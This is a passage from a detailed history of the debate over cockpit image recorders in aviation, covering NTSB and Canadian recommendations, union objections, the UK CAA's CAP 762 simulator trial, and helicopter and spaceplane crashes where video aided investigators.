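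Loeb, the NTSB's own witness, made the case for cameras harder to argue by saying he did not think the board had ever failed to solve an accident for lack of video. He argued that video would save time and money, because parties to an investigation often claim that the FDR is wrong. After the crash of Northwest 255 at Detroit, investigators spent a long time proving that the FDR's reading of the flaps was correct. The board had already spent more than $13 million on EgyptAir 990. Representative William Lipinski replied that Loeb's argument made the camera a second check on existing evidence, and that he would support it only if nothing else could supply the information needed to prevent accidents.

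Woerth predicted that investigators would be able to work out what happened on EgyptAir 990 without video. By 2002 the NTSB was satisfied that it had done so, but Egypt disagreed. Loeb's claim is true only if an accident counts as solved once the agency in charge is satisfied.

Representative James Oberstar offered some evidence that video could add to audio recordings. He recalled a safety symposium, many years earlier, at which Lufthansa's head of safety described filming crews with the understanding that nobody would be disciplined. The pilots were amazed to find that they did not always touch the control they said they were touching. Lufthansa did not continue the practice. Oberstar was recalling a talk and gave no figures, but the finding matters because investigators often rely on what pilots say to establish what they did.

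The airlines were less hostile than the pilots. Robert Frenzel of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, agreed that video might have helped with EgyptAir 990 and said some members thought cameras were inevitable. But he did not think the industry was ready to use them properly, and preferred to spend safety money on prevention.

The FAA first replied formally in June 2000, referring the matter to a committee on future flight data run by RTCA, a standards body. The NTSB protested that this was "neither consistent with the committee's mission nor responsive to the recommendations". The protest was slightly awkward because Hall and the FAA's administrator had jointly asked RTCA for the study the previous November. But the committee also said it had no mandate to respond to the board's video recommendations, as Carol Carmody of the NTSB later noted. In December 2001 it reported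 that image recording was feasible but wanted privacy protections in place before any requirement. Both of the NTSB's deadlines passed without a rule, and the board's *Require Image Recorders*, dated October 2008, still listed the FAA's response to each recommendation as unacceptable.

### Canada's recommendation A03-08

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which led the Swissair investigation, finished it on 27 March 2003. Investigators had established without cockpit images that a fire in the ceiling around the back of the cockpit led the crew to lose control, but they still wanted cameras. The board's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2003) endorsed the two American recommendations and called on regulators to "develop harmonized requirements" for image recorders that covered the cockpit. A common rule would have applied to foreign airlines beyond the reach of American regulation.

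Transport Canada, the country's regulator, agreed at first, and in June 2003 it promised to require video equipment in the cockpits of large commercial aeroplanes. By December 2005 it had made any rule conditional on international agreement, and in 2011 it said it would wait for an international solution to both the technical and the social questions. ICAO had deferred its own proposal until a task force finished work on protecting safety information. The call for regulators to act together had given each of them a reason to wait for the others, and in 2013 Transport Canada told the board to expect no further updates.

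The Canadian board closed the file in March 2026 and rated the overall response "Satisfactory in Part". It credited regulators with developing technical standards and stronger protection for recordings, but noted that no major aviation authority had required cockpit image recorders on large airliners. The board still believed cameras would substantially improve investigations. But it judged the remaining risk to be low, partly because investigators could continue to rely on other recorded information, much as Woerth had argued in 2000.

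## 2001 to 2009: the public hearing, the trials and the FAA's refusal

In its December 2001 report, the RTCA committee of industry, labour and government members called image recorders feasible but wanted privacy settled first. The NTSB and the FAA interpreted the report differently.

When Carol Carmody opened the NTSB's public hearing on image recorders on 27 July 2004, she mentioned only the finding that they were feasible. The board thought Congress had already dealt with privacy in 2000, when it extended the legal protection of voice recordings to video. "We've got the protections we've asked for from the Congress," Carmody said on the second day. The FAA paid more attention to the committee's condition. Steve Wallace, the head of its accident investigation office, called the protection of recordings "a matter of major concern" and asked what would happen to images after a crash abroad.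 The committee had reported about a year after Congress acted, so it probably wanted more protection than the new law provided.

By the time of the hearing, the board had added image recorders to its list of most wanted safety improvements. Accounts differ on whether it did so in 2002 or 2004, and Carmody's remarks show only that the recorders were on the list by July 2004.

### The investigators' case for cameras

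Frank Hilldrup, an investigator, spoke for the board, mostly about small aircraft that carried no recorders. In December 2003 the board had widened its request for these aircraft, asking for image recorders on new and existing turbine aircraft that flew commercially without an FDR.

One of his examples was a Beech King Air that crashed near Strasburg, Colorado, on 27 January 2001, killing all ten people aboard, most of them from Oklahoma State University's basketball team. The aircraft had lost the alternating current that powered the pilot's flight instruments. Investigators could not tell whether the pilot had failed to switch to a working backup supply or whether the backup, the switch or a relay had failed too. A picture of the switch and the warning panel might have shown which had happened. In October 2002 another King Air crashed in Minnesota, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven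 others, and investigators could not determine which of the two pilots was flying.

Lindsay Fenwick of ALPA asked Hilldrup whether a basic flight recorder and a CVR would have made the Wellstone investigation much easier. Hilldrup agreed that other recorders would have helped. His examples showed that small aircraft needed some kind of recorder, but not that it had to be a camera.

Ken Smart, the UK's chief inspector of air accidents, made most of the arguments for adding cameras to airliners alongside the FDR and CVR. He said pilots often communicate without speaking, and investigators commonly hear one say "look at this" without knowing what "this" was. An FDR also takes its readings before the data reaches the cockpit displays, so it may store a value that the pilots never saw. Before a Boeing 737 crashed at Kegworth, England, in 1989, severe vibration affected the engine instruments,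 and the FDR gave investigators little idea of what the crew could read. Smart added that investigators regularly struggle to tell which pilot was at the controls, and that both sometimes try to fly at once when things go wrong.

He also described a Korean Air Boeing 747 that rolled into the ground after taking off from London's Stansted Airport in 1999. Investigators found that the captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banked or pitched, had failed. They never fully understood why the three crew members had not acted on warnings that the instruments disagreed. The CVR did not help much because the crew said very little during the short flight.

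### ALPA's objections and the replies

Captain John Cox, ALPA's executive air safety chairman, answered for the pilots. He had asked the union's safety staff to list every unsolved US airline accident from the previous 20 years, and they could not find one. He argued that if investigators were already solving every case, cameras would not make airline accidents rarer.

Vernon Ellingstad, the NTSB's research director, objected to treating investigations as keeping score. The board exists to make recommendations, and Hilldrup said that more precise evidence would improve them and give them more momentum. The Stansted crash supports this argument, because investigators found the failed instrument but could not explain the crew's response to it.

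But camera advocates could not name a recommendation that images would have changed. Fenwick asked what difference images would have made to the ValuJet investigation. Carmody ruled most of the question out of order, and Hilldrup suggested that images might have shown whether the cockpit door was open and whether the crew used oxygen masks. When Fenwick asked whether images would have markedly changed the investigation of the 2000 Concorde crash near Paris, Smart said he did not know.

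Cox would rather have spent the money on better FDRs. He said the newest airliners recorded close to 1,000 parameters, and that these objective readings left less room for speculation than pictures. In the USAir 427 investigation, which he had helped with, the central question was whether the pilot had pushed the rudder pedal or the pedal had pushed his foot. He thought video could have misled investigators, whereas a sensor measuring force on the pedal would have settled the question. He was probably right, since a foot on a moving pedal can look much the same in both cases.

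Most airliners recorded far less than the newest ones. Doug Brazy of the NTSB noted that the FAA required aircraft built after August 2002 to record 88 parameters, those built in the previous two years to record 57, and those built between 1991 and 2000 to record 34. Cox wanted airlines to upgrade the older recorders before anyone bought cameras. Smart said that measuring the pilots' control forces would be a big and probably expensive step for many aircraft. Kevin Wood, who managed recorder programmes for the US Navy, said the largest cost was connecting a recorder to its sensors. A camera pointed at the instrument panel avoids much of this wiring, although it cannot measure force.

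Airlines also routinely analyse FDR data for signs of trouble, which can help to prevent accidents. Wood described a Navy estimate that such analysis could have reduced its most serious mishaps by about 12 per cent between January 1998 and September 2003, saving about $300 million. The Navy had made no such estimate for video. When Fenwick asked whether airlines could use images in the same way, Hilldrup could not think of an example. Smart called the idea "a little bit of a pipe dream" while litigation was increasing. Wallace said the FAA would ultimately prefer to use recorders to spot trends, which put it closer to ALPA than to the NTSB on this point.

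Cox's third objection was that images mislead. He had taken part in about 20 simulator sessions filmed for training, and had found the sound more useful than the pictures. He said pilots often touch a switch without moving it as they read through a checklist, and that it is hard to tell on video whether they moved it. A pilot's column in Flying also reported that many pilots considered the audio the most valuable part of a training video. But pictures may be worth more to an accident investigator than to an instructor, who can ask the crew what they did. An investigator cannot do that if the crew died in the crash.

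Smart replied that investigators check every kind of evidence against the rest. He added that engineers usually fit cameras for test flights, even though the aircraft already carries far more sensors than an airliner, because unexpected things happen at the limits of its performance. He thought accidents were similar.

Like Woerth before him, Cox doubted that a camera would have helped on SilkAir 185, because a piece of tape could block its view. That is true, but the recording might have shown who applied the tape. The NTSB wanted to put the recorders' circuit breakers out of the crew's reach, but John David of the Allied Pilots Association warned that pilots might need to switch off a burning recorder. He said the Swissair 111 crew had been unable to cut the power to a retrofitted video system that caught fire. Hilldrup called this a valid point and expected the FAA to examine it.

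### Encryption and foreign courts

The pilots also feared what might happen to images outside the United States, where American law could not protect them. Smart shared this concern and said that in some European countries recordings went straight from the crash site to the judicial authorities.

In May 2002 Smart discussed the slow progress on cameras with the NTSB's chairman, Marion Blakey, and they agreed that he should write to IFALPA. He suggested encrypting the images so that replaying them would require three keys, one each held by accident investigators, the recorder's manufacturer and IFALPA. The three would combine their keys only when all were satisfied that the country where the images would be replayed could protect the recording. IFALPA noted the letter at a meeting in South Africa, but Smart said that members found the idea a little too radical to answer.

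Wallace asked how the scheme could work with ICAO's rules, which put the country where an accident happens in charge of the investigation. Smart said that country would hold the investigators' key. However, the manufacturer or the pilots could still refuse to supply their keys. The scheme would have protected pilots much more strongly than a promise of confidentiality, but it would also have let them block evidence about their colleagues' conduct. Christopher Julius, the NTSB's attorney, saw no easy technical solution.

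Carmody preferred to work through ICAO. She said the United States would first need its own FAA rule and could then ask other countries to follow. That would have meant installing the cameras before the protection abroad was in place, but the unions wanted the protection first.

### How the British trial worked

Participants at the hearing also discussed the interim results of a trial by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). After Kegworth, Smart's organisation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), had asked the CAA to study cockpit image recording. The CAA first fitted cameras to a British Airways Boeing 747 in normal service. It then ran a simulator trial to find out what images would add to an investigation.

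The final report, the CAA's *The Effectiveness of Image Recorder Systems in Accident Investigations* (2006), is usually known by its number, CAP 762. An AAIB investigator and two training captains from the British pilots' union, BALPA, wrote four scenarios that were meant to favour neither side:

- an engine failure during a turn after take-off
- a burst tyre that drained the hydraulic systems
- an engine fire followed by violent changes in the wind
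- a damaged engine combined with the loss of flight displays.

Three other BALPA pilots flew the four scenarios in a Boeing 737 simulator. The same captain flew all four, and two first officers took turns. The pilots knew to expect trouble but not what would fail, and they often coped so well that the team had to add more problems to produce a serious incident.

AD Aerospace, a camera manufacturer, supplied five colour cameras, which the team mounted on a bar just behind and above the pilots. Four covered the instruments, the throttles and the centre panel. The fifth showed the whole cockpit, and investigators were to use its images only as a last resort because the crew could be identified from them. No camera covered the overhead panel, so investigators could not check some of its warning lights.

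The CAA also looked for a way to keep the pilots' faces out of the recordings. It proposed putting cameras in two corners, each angled to miss the head and shoulders of the pilot it pointed towards, and using software to join the two pictures. A test during installation suggested this could work. The team also acted out fights, intrusions and seat changes, and the cameras captured them all without showing the pilots' faces. A pilot who walked straight towards a camera would still be identifiable.

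Two investigators then examined the flights separately. Axel Thiel of Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, began with the flight data and cockpit sound. Philippe Plantin de Hugues of the French agency, the BEA, began with the silent images. Each wrote a report on every scenario, then received the remaining material and wrote a second report. The CAA compared their reports with what had happened in the simulator.

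### What the images showed

| Subject | What investigators could learn from the images | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Blank displays | That a screen had failed, even when the crew never mentioned it | The simulator could not reproduce bright daylight |
| Failed actions | That a pilot had tried something without success, such as deploying the thrust reversers | The action had to be in view |
| Checklists and gestures | Whether the crew followed a procedure, and some of their silent communication | The images had no sound |
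| Incapacitation | That a pilot had slumped forwards | If a pilot slumped backwards, they could only infer it from a long lack of movement |
| Smoke | Possibly that smoke was present | It had to be dense enough and in view |
| Workload | How busy the pilots' hands were | In the first two scenarios, neither investigator remarked on an excessive physical workload |
| Attention | Where a pilot pointed | They could not tell what a pilot was looking at |

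The CAA had not expected images to reveal failed actions. An FDR records a control's position, so if a pilot pulls a lever that will not move, the data shows no change. Unless the crew discusses the problem, the CVR may not help either, and investigators could wrongly conclude that the pilot did nothing. Images could clear the pilot of blame in such a case. They could also clear a crew whose displays were blank, because investigators might otherwise assume that the crew had ignored information that the FDR recorded but the screens never showed.

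The pilots' answers in the trial also supported one of Smart's arguments. The CAA asked them why they had said so little during some of the failures. In nearly all cases, they replied that both pilots could see what was happening and knew what the other had to do. A well-trained crew may therefore say very little for a CVR to record.

### How investigators misread the images

Plantin de Hugues's first report on the Glasgow engine failure shows how an investigator can go wrong when working from images alone. He correctly identified the failed engine and the electrical and hydraulic warnings that followed. But he suggested that birds might have hit the engine, although the team had programmed it to stop. He also placed the aircraft over Saint-Pré, apparently mistaking the flight for one from Geneva.

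Thiel, working from the FDR and CVR, wrote that he could not establish why the engine had stopped. He wrongly concluded that the aircraft had landed safely, although the simulator had recorded a descent rate that counted as a crash.

At the NTSB hearing, Brazy had described two more errors from the CAA's interim paper. An analyst had mistimed a display failure by 18 seconds and so got wrong whether it happened before or after take-off. The other error was about which pilot was flying, and it weakens the case for cameras more because investigators had hoped that images would show this.

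The main chapters of CAP 762 describe the errors but do not count them. A count could not have given a reliable error rate, because it would have come from only two people's reports on four simulated flights.

The CAA asked the AAIB to explain the mistakes. The AAIB blamed the conditions of the trial, in which each investigator had worked without colleagues to consult or wreckage to examine. It thought the cross-checks in a normal investigation would have caught most of the errors. Smart had made the same complaint at the hearing, comparing the method to locking someone in a cupboard until they had the answer. The explanation is reasonable, but the AAIB was not neutral, because it had been calling for research on cockpit cameras since Kegworth.

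The disagreement over smoke in the fourth scenario is harder to attribute to working alone. Thiel reported smoke in the cockpit, but Plantin de Hugues did not. Thiel had already heard about it on the CVR and knew to look for it. When the whole team watched the images together, they still could not agree whether the faint patterns were smoke or changes in the lighting. This suggests that investigators partly see what other evidence has led them to expect. If so, images that seem to confirm the CVR may not be a fully independent check on it.

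The CAA concluded that investigators should never rely on images alone and should have special training to interpret them. Cox had used the interim results to argue that a camera would be of little use as an aircraft's only recorder. This was a problem for the NTSB's small-aircraft proposal, since many of those aircraft would have had no other recorder. But the trial's conditions were harder than those the NTSB proposed, because Plantin de Hugues began without sound, whereas Hilldrup expected an image recorder on the Wellstone flight to capture the pilots' conversation. Smart said an image recorder would be better than nothing in an aircraft with no other recorder. On an airliner, investigators could check the images against the FDR and CVR, as the CAA recommended.

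### Whether cameras would change how pilots fly

At the hearing, David cited a warning from the CAA's interim paper that monitoring people during complex tasks makes them perform worse, and asked whether cameras would impair pilots in their daily work. Smart doubted it and asked whether voice recorders had impaired crews. David said he had no idea.

The trial did not show whether cameras affect how crews fly, because the CAA did not compare flights with and without them. The CAA based its warning on earlier psychological research, including a 1965 paper by Robert Zajonc on how the presence of other people affects performance. Zajonc argued that an audience tends to hinder people who are learning a task but helps those who have mastered it. Pilots practise emergency procedures repeatedly, so cameras could help or hinder them, and the effect would probably be most worrying in a novel emergency.

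The CAA also reported that people find having their faces filmed more intrusive than having their voices recorded. People can get used to cameras, but one researcher told the CAA that they are likely to notice the cameras again when something disrupts their normal routine, as an emergency would. The CAA therefore recommended that regulators consider prohibiting cameras that point at pilots' faces, because investigators had not needed them. The CAA thought cameras placed behind the crew might cause less stress, but it did not test this.

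Both sides could cite CAP 762. It found that images could help investigators if operators installed the cameras properly and investigators analysed the pictures alongside other recordings, but also that image recorders were less effective than some investigation agencies had claimed. FlightGlobal's *CAA report says flightdeck video could yield useful information* warned in its headline that investigators "could easily be misled by it". The CAA did not recommend requiring image recorders, and left the costs and benefits to a later study.

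### The American test and TSO-C176

The FAA and the NTSB also jointly ran a proof-of-concept test of an image recording system, as part of an FAA study of whether the proposal for small aircraft was justified. The NTSB sent its comments and analysis in January 2006. According to the NTSB's *Transportation Safety*, the FAA told Congress in 2008 that it was still reviewing the matter. The FAA was considering further tests on helicopters but had not indicated that it planned to require the systems.

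In 2006 the FAA issued TSO-C176, a technical standard for cockpit image recorders, but did not require anyone to install them. The standard made it harder to argue that the technology was not ready, and it helped operators that wanted to install cameras voluntarily. Without a mandate, manufacturers had no guaranteed market among the airlines.

The FAA repeatedly answered the NTSB's requests by saying it had found no compelling evidence to justify a requirement. At the hearing, Wallace had repeated a common observation from cost-benefit analysts that a recorder never prevents the accident it is recording. To justify a rule on those terms, the NTSB would have had to show that better evidence from one crash would prevent others. Its witnesses had argued that images would make investigations faster and more precise, but they did not estimate how many accidents this would prevent.

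## 2010 to 2025: investigations that had cockpit images

Two helicopter manufacturers fitted cameras despite the FAA's refusal. According to The Air Current, Airbus Helicopters, then called Eurocopter, made a cockpit recorder standard on its AS350 in 2010 and later added it to other models. Robinson introduced one in 2021 and now fits it across its range. Investigators obtained cockpit images from crashes of these aircraft and of an experimental spaceplane, so the unions' claim that cameras add little could finally be tested outside a simulator.

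### Why cameras spread in helicopters

Many pilots of small aircraft have no union, so manufacturers faced little organised opposition to image recorders. Robinson also had an unusually strong reason to want evidence, because its helicopters had occasionally broken up in flight for more than four decades and investigators could seldom say why. Some people in the industry disagreed about whether the design or the pilots were to blame. The mother of one victim founded a company to develop the kind of recorder that might have shown what caused her son's death.

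David Smith, Robinson's chief executive, compared the company's contractual access to recorder data to Tesla's and called the permission "a necessary part of buying an aircraft from us". He acknowledged limits on anonymity, security and punitive use, but these are the company's own promises, and he named no outside body to enforce them. Unlike an airline union, which can bargain over such terms, a helicopter buyer has to accept them or choose another manufacturer.

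Investigators also found images that people had recorded for other purposes. In 2013 the NTSB's laboratory analysed 53 image devices from aircraft, according to slides by the NTSB (2014). Only six were purpose-built cockpit recorders, all from AS350s. Most of the others were GoPros, phones and similar cameras.

### Talkeetna, 2013

On the night of 30 March 2013, an Alaska state police AS350 helicopter picked up a stranded snowmobiler near Talkeetna. It crashed about seven minutes after take-off, killing the pilot, a state trooper and the snowmobiler. A small Appareo Systems recorder on the cockpit ceiling had filmed the instruments and some of the pilot's movements from behind.

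The NTSB's *Crash Following Encounter with Instrument Meteorological Conditions* (2014) sets out plenty of other evidence. A portable GPS unit had stored the flight path, which ended in erratic turns, climbs and descents. Nearby witnesses described heavy snow. The pilot had not logged a helicopter flight on instruments since 1986. From this evidence alone, the NTSB could probably have concluded that he flew into cloud, became disoriented and lost control.

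Only the images showed that, as the helicopter climbed and turned with its nose high, the pilot pulled a knob to "cage" the attitude indicator, which resets it to show level flight. This was a mistake because pilots should cage the indicator only when the aircraft is level. The indicator then gave him false readings, and he had already disabled another instrument that might have helped him.

The NTSB concluded that the pilot had distrusted the attitude indicator, perhaps only because he was disoriented. But investigators also found that this model could not show more than 25 degrees of pitch, so it may have stopped moving as the nose rose and looked broken. An FAA handbook implied that such instruments usually had a much wider range. The NTSB asked the FAA to correct the handbook and warn pilots about the limit.

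At the 2004 hearing, supporters of cameras could not name a recommendation that images would have changed. The NTSB had now made two recommendations because of images. Their safety value is less certain, since the board acknowledged that knowing about the limit might not have changed what this pilot did.

The images also helped rule out other causes. Fire had destroyed much of the helicopter, and investigators could not trace the flight controls from end to end. The images showed normal engine readings, no warning lights and no sign that the helicopter needed the extra power that a heavy load of ice would have required.

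The Alaska pilot's microphone had a small light whose beam moved with his head, which gave investigators some idea of where he was directing his attention. The images in the British simulator trial had given no such indication. Even with the light, the NTSB could not tell when the pilot was looking through his night vision goggles and when he was looking beneath them at the instruments. It also could not establish whether he meant to make the final left turn. The recorder captured no speech because nobody had connected it to the intercom.

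A manager at the Alaska Department of Public Safety had wanted the recorder for discipline, not safety monitoring. The director of the department's wildlife troopers suspected the pilot of concealing his part in damage to another helicopter, complained that he could not "take sanctions" against him, and then insisted on buying the device. Pilots' unions fear this use of recorders, but the device provided the NTSB's best evidence. The NTSB listed the department's punitive culture among the causes of the crash because it discouraged the pilot from sharing information about risks. In August 2014 the department reported that its safety officer now reviewed recordings to monitor flight safety.

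### Other AS350 crashes

The NTSB's 2020 recommendation report, *Install Flight Data, Audio, and Image Recorder Systems on all Turbine-Powered Helicopters*, described two more crashes with usable images. In one of them, in 2018, a pilot in normal cruise moved the engine throttle to idle. He did not lower the collective, the lever that controls the rotor's lift, far enough to keep the rotor turning at a safe speed. He muted the low-rotor-speed warning, and the helicopter hit the water. Without the recorder, investigators might have suspected an engine failure. The images showed that he had moved the throttle on purpose, but not why.

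In 2014 a helicopter pilot landed in a buffeting crosswind and got out with the engine throttle at flight idle. The helicopter shook more and more violently, then rolled over until its rotor blades hit the ground. The NTSB said it would not have understood this accident without the cockpit images.

On 3 July 2015 an air ambulance helicopter crashed into a car park in Frisco, Colorado, just after lifting off from a hospital heliport, killing the pilot and seriously injuring two flight nurses, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control at Takeoff* (2017). The helicopter had a camera, but fire destroyed the recorder's data. Although surveillance cameras filmed much of the accident from outside, the NTSB could not determine why the pilot had left a hydraulic check unfinished or what warnings he had seen.

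The Talkeetna recorder had no fire protection either. It survived because the impact threw it clear of the cockpit before the wreckage burned. This is why the NTSB has kept asking for recorders built to survive a crash, which cost more than a simple camera.

### SpaceShipTwo, 2014

SpaceShipTwo was an experimental rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic. On 31 October 2014 it broke up over California about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, parachuted to the ground with serious injuries.

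The craft had a "feather" system, which pivoted its twin tail booms upwards for re-entry. The crew were supposed to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4 and extend it later with a separate handle. According to the NTSB, the cockpit camera and flight data showed that Alsbury unlocked it just after Mach 0.8. At that speed, the forces on the tail overpowered the mechanism holding it down, and the feather extended by itself. A statement published by SpaceRef gives the unlocking speed as Mach 0.92, but both accounts have Alsbury unlocking the feather about 14 seconds too early.

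Besides the video, investigators had extensive telemetry from the flight, according to Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, in The Christian Science Monitor's *SpaceShipTwo crash investigators*. Telemetry could show when the locks opened, but Siebold could not have explained why. He did not know that Alsbury had unlocked the feather, according to Fox News' *SpaceShipTwo pilot unaware 'feather' system was unlocked* (2015). Without the camera, the NTSB would have had to rule out a fault in the locks and an action that Siebold had forgotten. It could probably have done so, but the images made it much simpler to establish that Alsbury had unlocked the feather.

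The board could not determine why Alsbury acted early (collectSPACE, 2015), but it pointed to his workload. He was recalling tasks from memory under time pressure, with vibration and loads he had not recently experienced, according to Air & Space's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error*.

Although the NTSB identified Alsbury, it mainly blamed Scaled Composites, giving the probable cause as the company's failure to protect against the possibility that "a single human error could result in a catastrophic hazard". This is some reassurance for pilots who expect video to turn every investigation into a search for a culprit, though the magazine's headline still put pilot error first.

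### The Robinson R66 break-up, 2023

On 26 October 2023 a Robinson R66 broke up near Hawks Nest, New South Wales, killing the pilot, the only person aboard. It was the first break-up of a Robinson helicopter for which investigators had cockpit video and flight data, according to *R66 helicopter mast bumping accident highlights underappreciated risk posed by turbulence* (Head, 2025). They obtained the recordings partly by luck, because a member of the public found the recorder on a beach.

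Robinson helicopters tend to roll sharply to the right in low-G, a near-weightless state in which the rotor stops carrying the helicopter's weight. Pilots instinctively push the cyclic, the main control stick, to the left, but this can make the rotor hub strike its mast, which may break up the aircraft. The pilot should first ease the stick back to put weight on the rotor again.

*Loss of control and in-flight break-up involving Robinson R66, VH-KFT* (2025) describes how the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated whether turbulence or the pilot had caused the low-G condition. Robinson supplied a video of another R66 in which a measuring tape showed the stick's position in one-inch steps. Investigators laid this scale over the accident footage and measured the stick's forward and backward movement every half second for the last 13 seconds. They compared the results with readings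 from the recorder's accelerometers.

As the load on the helicopter fell from about 1.5 G to 0.9 G, the pilot moved the stick a quarter of an inch forward. The load then fell to zero without further stick movement. The ATSB concluded that the pilot had contributed to the low-G condition and that turbulence had probably caused the second drop. The helicopter rolled about 285 degrees and broke up within 3.5 seconds. The pilot probably had too little time to recognise the problem and respond correctly.

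The report supported both sides of the old argument. The pilot was flying at 115 knots, although Robinson recommended 60 to 70 in significant turbulence. He had been using his phone and was holding food in his right hand, so he took the stick with his left, which made it harder to reach the collective and slow down. But the ATSB found that the helicopter's asymmetrical tail stabiliser had significantly increased the roll. In its handbook, Robinson had warned pilots not to push the stick forward but had not told them that turbulence alone could cause low-G.

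Earlier investigations could not separate these causes. New Zealand's accident investigators had written after one break-up that such accidents were unlikely to be fully understood without recorded images or other data. The NTSB could not explain why an R66 broke up in South Dakota in 2011.

Even with the images, the ATSB could not tell whether the pilot had pushed the stick forward deliberately or because he was using the wrong hand, whether he would have slowed down if his right hand had been free, or whether the helicopter would have survived if he had not pushed the stick left. The pilot had an undisclosed medical condition, and searchers never recovered his body, but the video and sound showed no sign that he was impaired.

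Robinson now fits a symmetrical stabiliser to new helicopters and offers it for older ones. The video was only partly responsible for this change, since Head reported that the new design came from the company's own studies of the roll. The video is more clearly linked to Robinson's safety notices on turbulence, low-G and distraction, which the company is rewriting to include lessons from the crash. Smith also hopes to turn such accidents into simulator exercises.

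Smith, who said he had rewatched the video "a thousand times", thought the ATSB's neutral wording understated how distracted the pilot had been. Robinson has an interest in emphasising the pilot's behaviour over the design of its aircraft, and its access to the footage helps it do so. Anonymising the data also does little to hide the pilot's identity after a fatal crash, because the aircraft's registration is public and only one person was flying.

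The ATSB released part of the footage, which showed the pilot holding a bowl with a sandwich in it. Australian Aviation's *Pilot caught eating on camera before fatal helicopter crash* (2025) included an image from the ATSB. The food was relevant to the accident because it explained why he used his left hand. But the ATSB could have explained this in words, as US law would probably have required the NTSB to do. The investigators themselves, rather than a leaker, gave the press the kind of picture that pilots' unions had warned about.

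### Whether the images misled anyone

None of these investigations is known to have reached a false conclusion because of its images, but that doesn't show that the images were always read correctly. In the British trial, the organisers could catch investigators' mistakes because they knew what had happened in the simulator. After a real crash, nobody has the correct answer, so a misreading may go unnoticed unless other evidence contradicts it.

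Filming an instrument is a good way to learn what the pilot saw, but it can mislead investigators if the instrument is wrong. In the Talkeetna film, the pilot caged the attitude indicator, and the camera kept filming it although it no longer showed the helicopter's true attitude. Investigators knew to distrust the reading because the film also showed him pulling the knob. The ATSB had a milder version of this problem with the R66, whose airspeed needle jumped about in the turbulence and may not have reflected real changes in speed.

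### The recommendations of 2013 and 2020

On 6 May 2013, five weeks after the Talkeetna crash, the NTSB renewed its request for recorders on small aircraft. Recommendation A-13-12 covered new turbine-powered aircraft without an FDR and a CVR, and A-13-13 covered existing ones. Both applied to airline and charter aircraft and to those flying under Part 91, the general rules that cover private flights. Each aircraft would carry a crash-resistant system that recorded sound, flight data and images of the cockpit, with as much of the outside view as possible.

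The FAA objected mainly to the cost. According to The Air Current, it estimated that the recorders could cost the industry as much as $180 million. In August 2014 it told the NTSB that it could not estimate how many lives they would save and preferred to encourage voluntary installation. The FAA was also constrained by the White House budget office, which has to agree that a proposed rule's benefits exceed its costs.

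The NTSB replied that the aircraft it wanted to equip had been in 466 accidents since January 2007, which had killed 246 people. In 55 of those accidents, or about 12 per cent, the board's finding on the cause contained some uncertainty. This suggests how often a recorder might help, although a camera would not have resolved all 55. Even a firm finding can leave out something useful. After a helicopter lost both engines over Missouri in 2017, the NTSB established that the pilot had not switched on the fuel transfer pumps. It could not establish why, although he survived and said he had checked his work.

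Voluntary installation progressed slowly. The NTSB found that 159 of the 185 fatal accidents it investigated between 2005 and 2017 in this group, or 86 per cent, involved aircraft with no recorder of any kind. In 2016 the FAA said it had no documentation that operators were equipping their fleets and no means of collecting it. In May 2020 the NTSB therefore asked six helicopter manufacturers to act without waiting for a rule:

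| Recommendation | Turbine helicopters covered | What the manufacturers should do |
|---|---|---|
| A-20-27 | New, without an FDR and a CVR | Install a crash-resistant recorder for images, sound and flight data |
| A-20-28 | New, with both recorders | Add a crash-protected image recorder |
| A-20-29 | Existing, without an FDR or a CVR | Offer a way to install the combined recorder |
| A-20-30 | Existing, with both recorders | Offer a way to add an image recorder |

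Robinson's first recorders followed a year later, and in 2025 an FAA advisory committee supported cameras in charter helicopters.

IFALPA opposed even using cameras aimed at a helicopter's instrument panel as a cheap substitute for an FDR. It told Flight International that such cameras could still capture identifiable crew members, and it feared that the images would end up on YouTube and devastate the families. It was right about what the cameras capture. But at Talkeetna, the investigators needed to see the pilot's hand as well as the instrument, because the hand showed why the reading had changed. Cropping out the crew would protect them better but would remove some of the most useful evidence.

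### How far this evidence applies to airliners

An airliner's FDR would already have recorded much of what these cameras supplied. The ATSB had to use video to measure the R66's stick movements and read its airspeed dial because the helicopter had no sensors to record either. A modern airliner records both. The helicopter cases are therefore weaker evidence for cameras in airliners than for recorders in small aircraft.

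The NTSB's 2020 report also contains good evidence for ALPA's preference for better data. Two Sikorsky S-76 helicopters that suddenly went out of control, one in 2005 and one in 2015, carried combined flight data and voice recorders. Without relying on a cockpit camera, investigators used the recordings to narrow their search to the flight controls, where they found debris in a hydraulic actuator after the first accident and a disconnected rod after the second. The first discovery led to urgent safety recommendations and the second to an emergency inspection order.

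An airliner's recorders would also miss some of what the cameras showed. An FDR would not show that a pilot had food in one hand and would probably not record someone caging an instrument. A CVR would help only if the pilots talked about these actions.

The NTSB's main argument for image recorders in airliners is that investigators need to know which pilot moved a control. The Talkeetna and R66 crashes can't test that argument because each helicopter had only one pilot. A 2016 crash in Florida is more relevant because the Sikorsky S-61N had two pilots and a CVR. Both engines lost power during a test flight, and the NTSB could not determine what each pilot had done. But the helicopter had no FDR, so better flight data might have answered some of the same questions as cockpit images.

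SpaceShipTwo is the best comparison with airline flights because it had two pilots, extensive flight data and a camera. It is only one case, and test crews expect far more monitoring than airline pilots do. Still, the camera showed which pilot had moved a control, and the other pilot had not known that it was moved.

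## 2010 to 2022: routine monitoring, Germanwings and the renewed recommendation

Airline pilots had accepted voice recorders as a source of evidence after accidents, but they feared managers would also use them to monitor ordinary flights. In 2010 the NTSB proposed a limited form of such monitoring, and a senator proposed a much harsher one.

### Colgan 3407 and listening to routine flights

Both proposals followed the crash of Colgan Air 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop that stalled near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died. FlightGlobal reported from the NTSB's hearing that May that the voice recording showed the pilots had chatted casually for much of the flight. FAA rules ban such talk during critical phases of flight. When the stall warning activated, the captain pulled back on the control column, although pilots have to lower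 the nose to recover from a stall.

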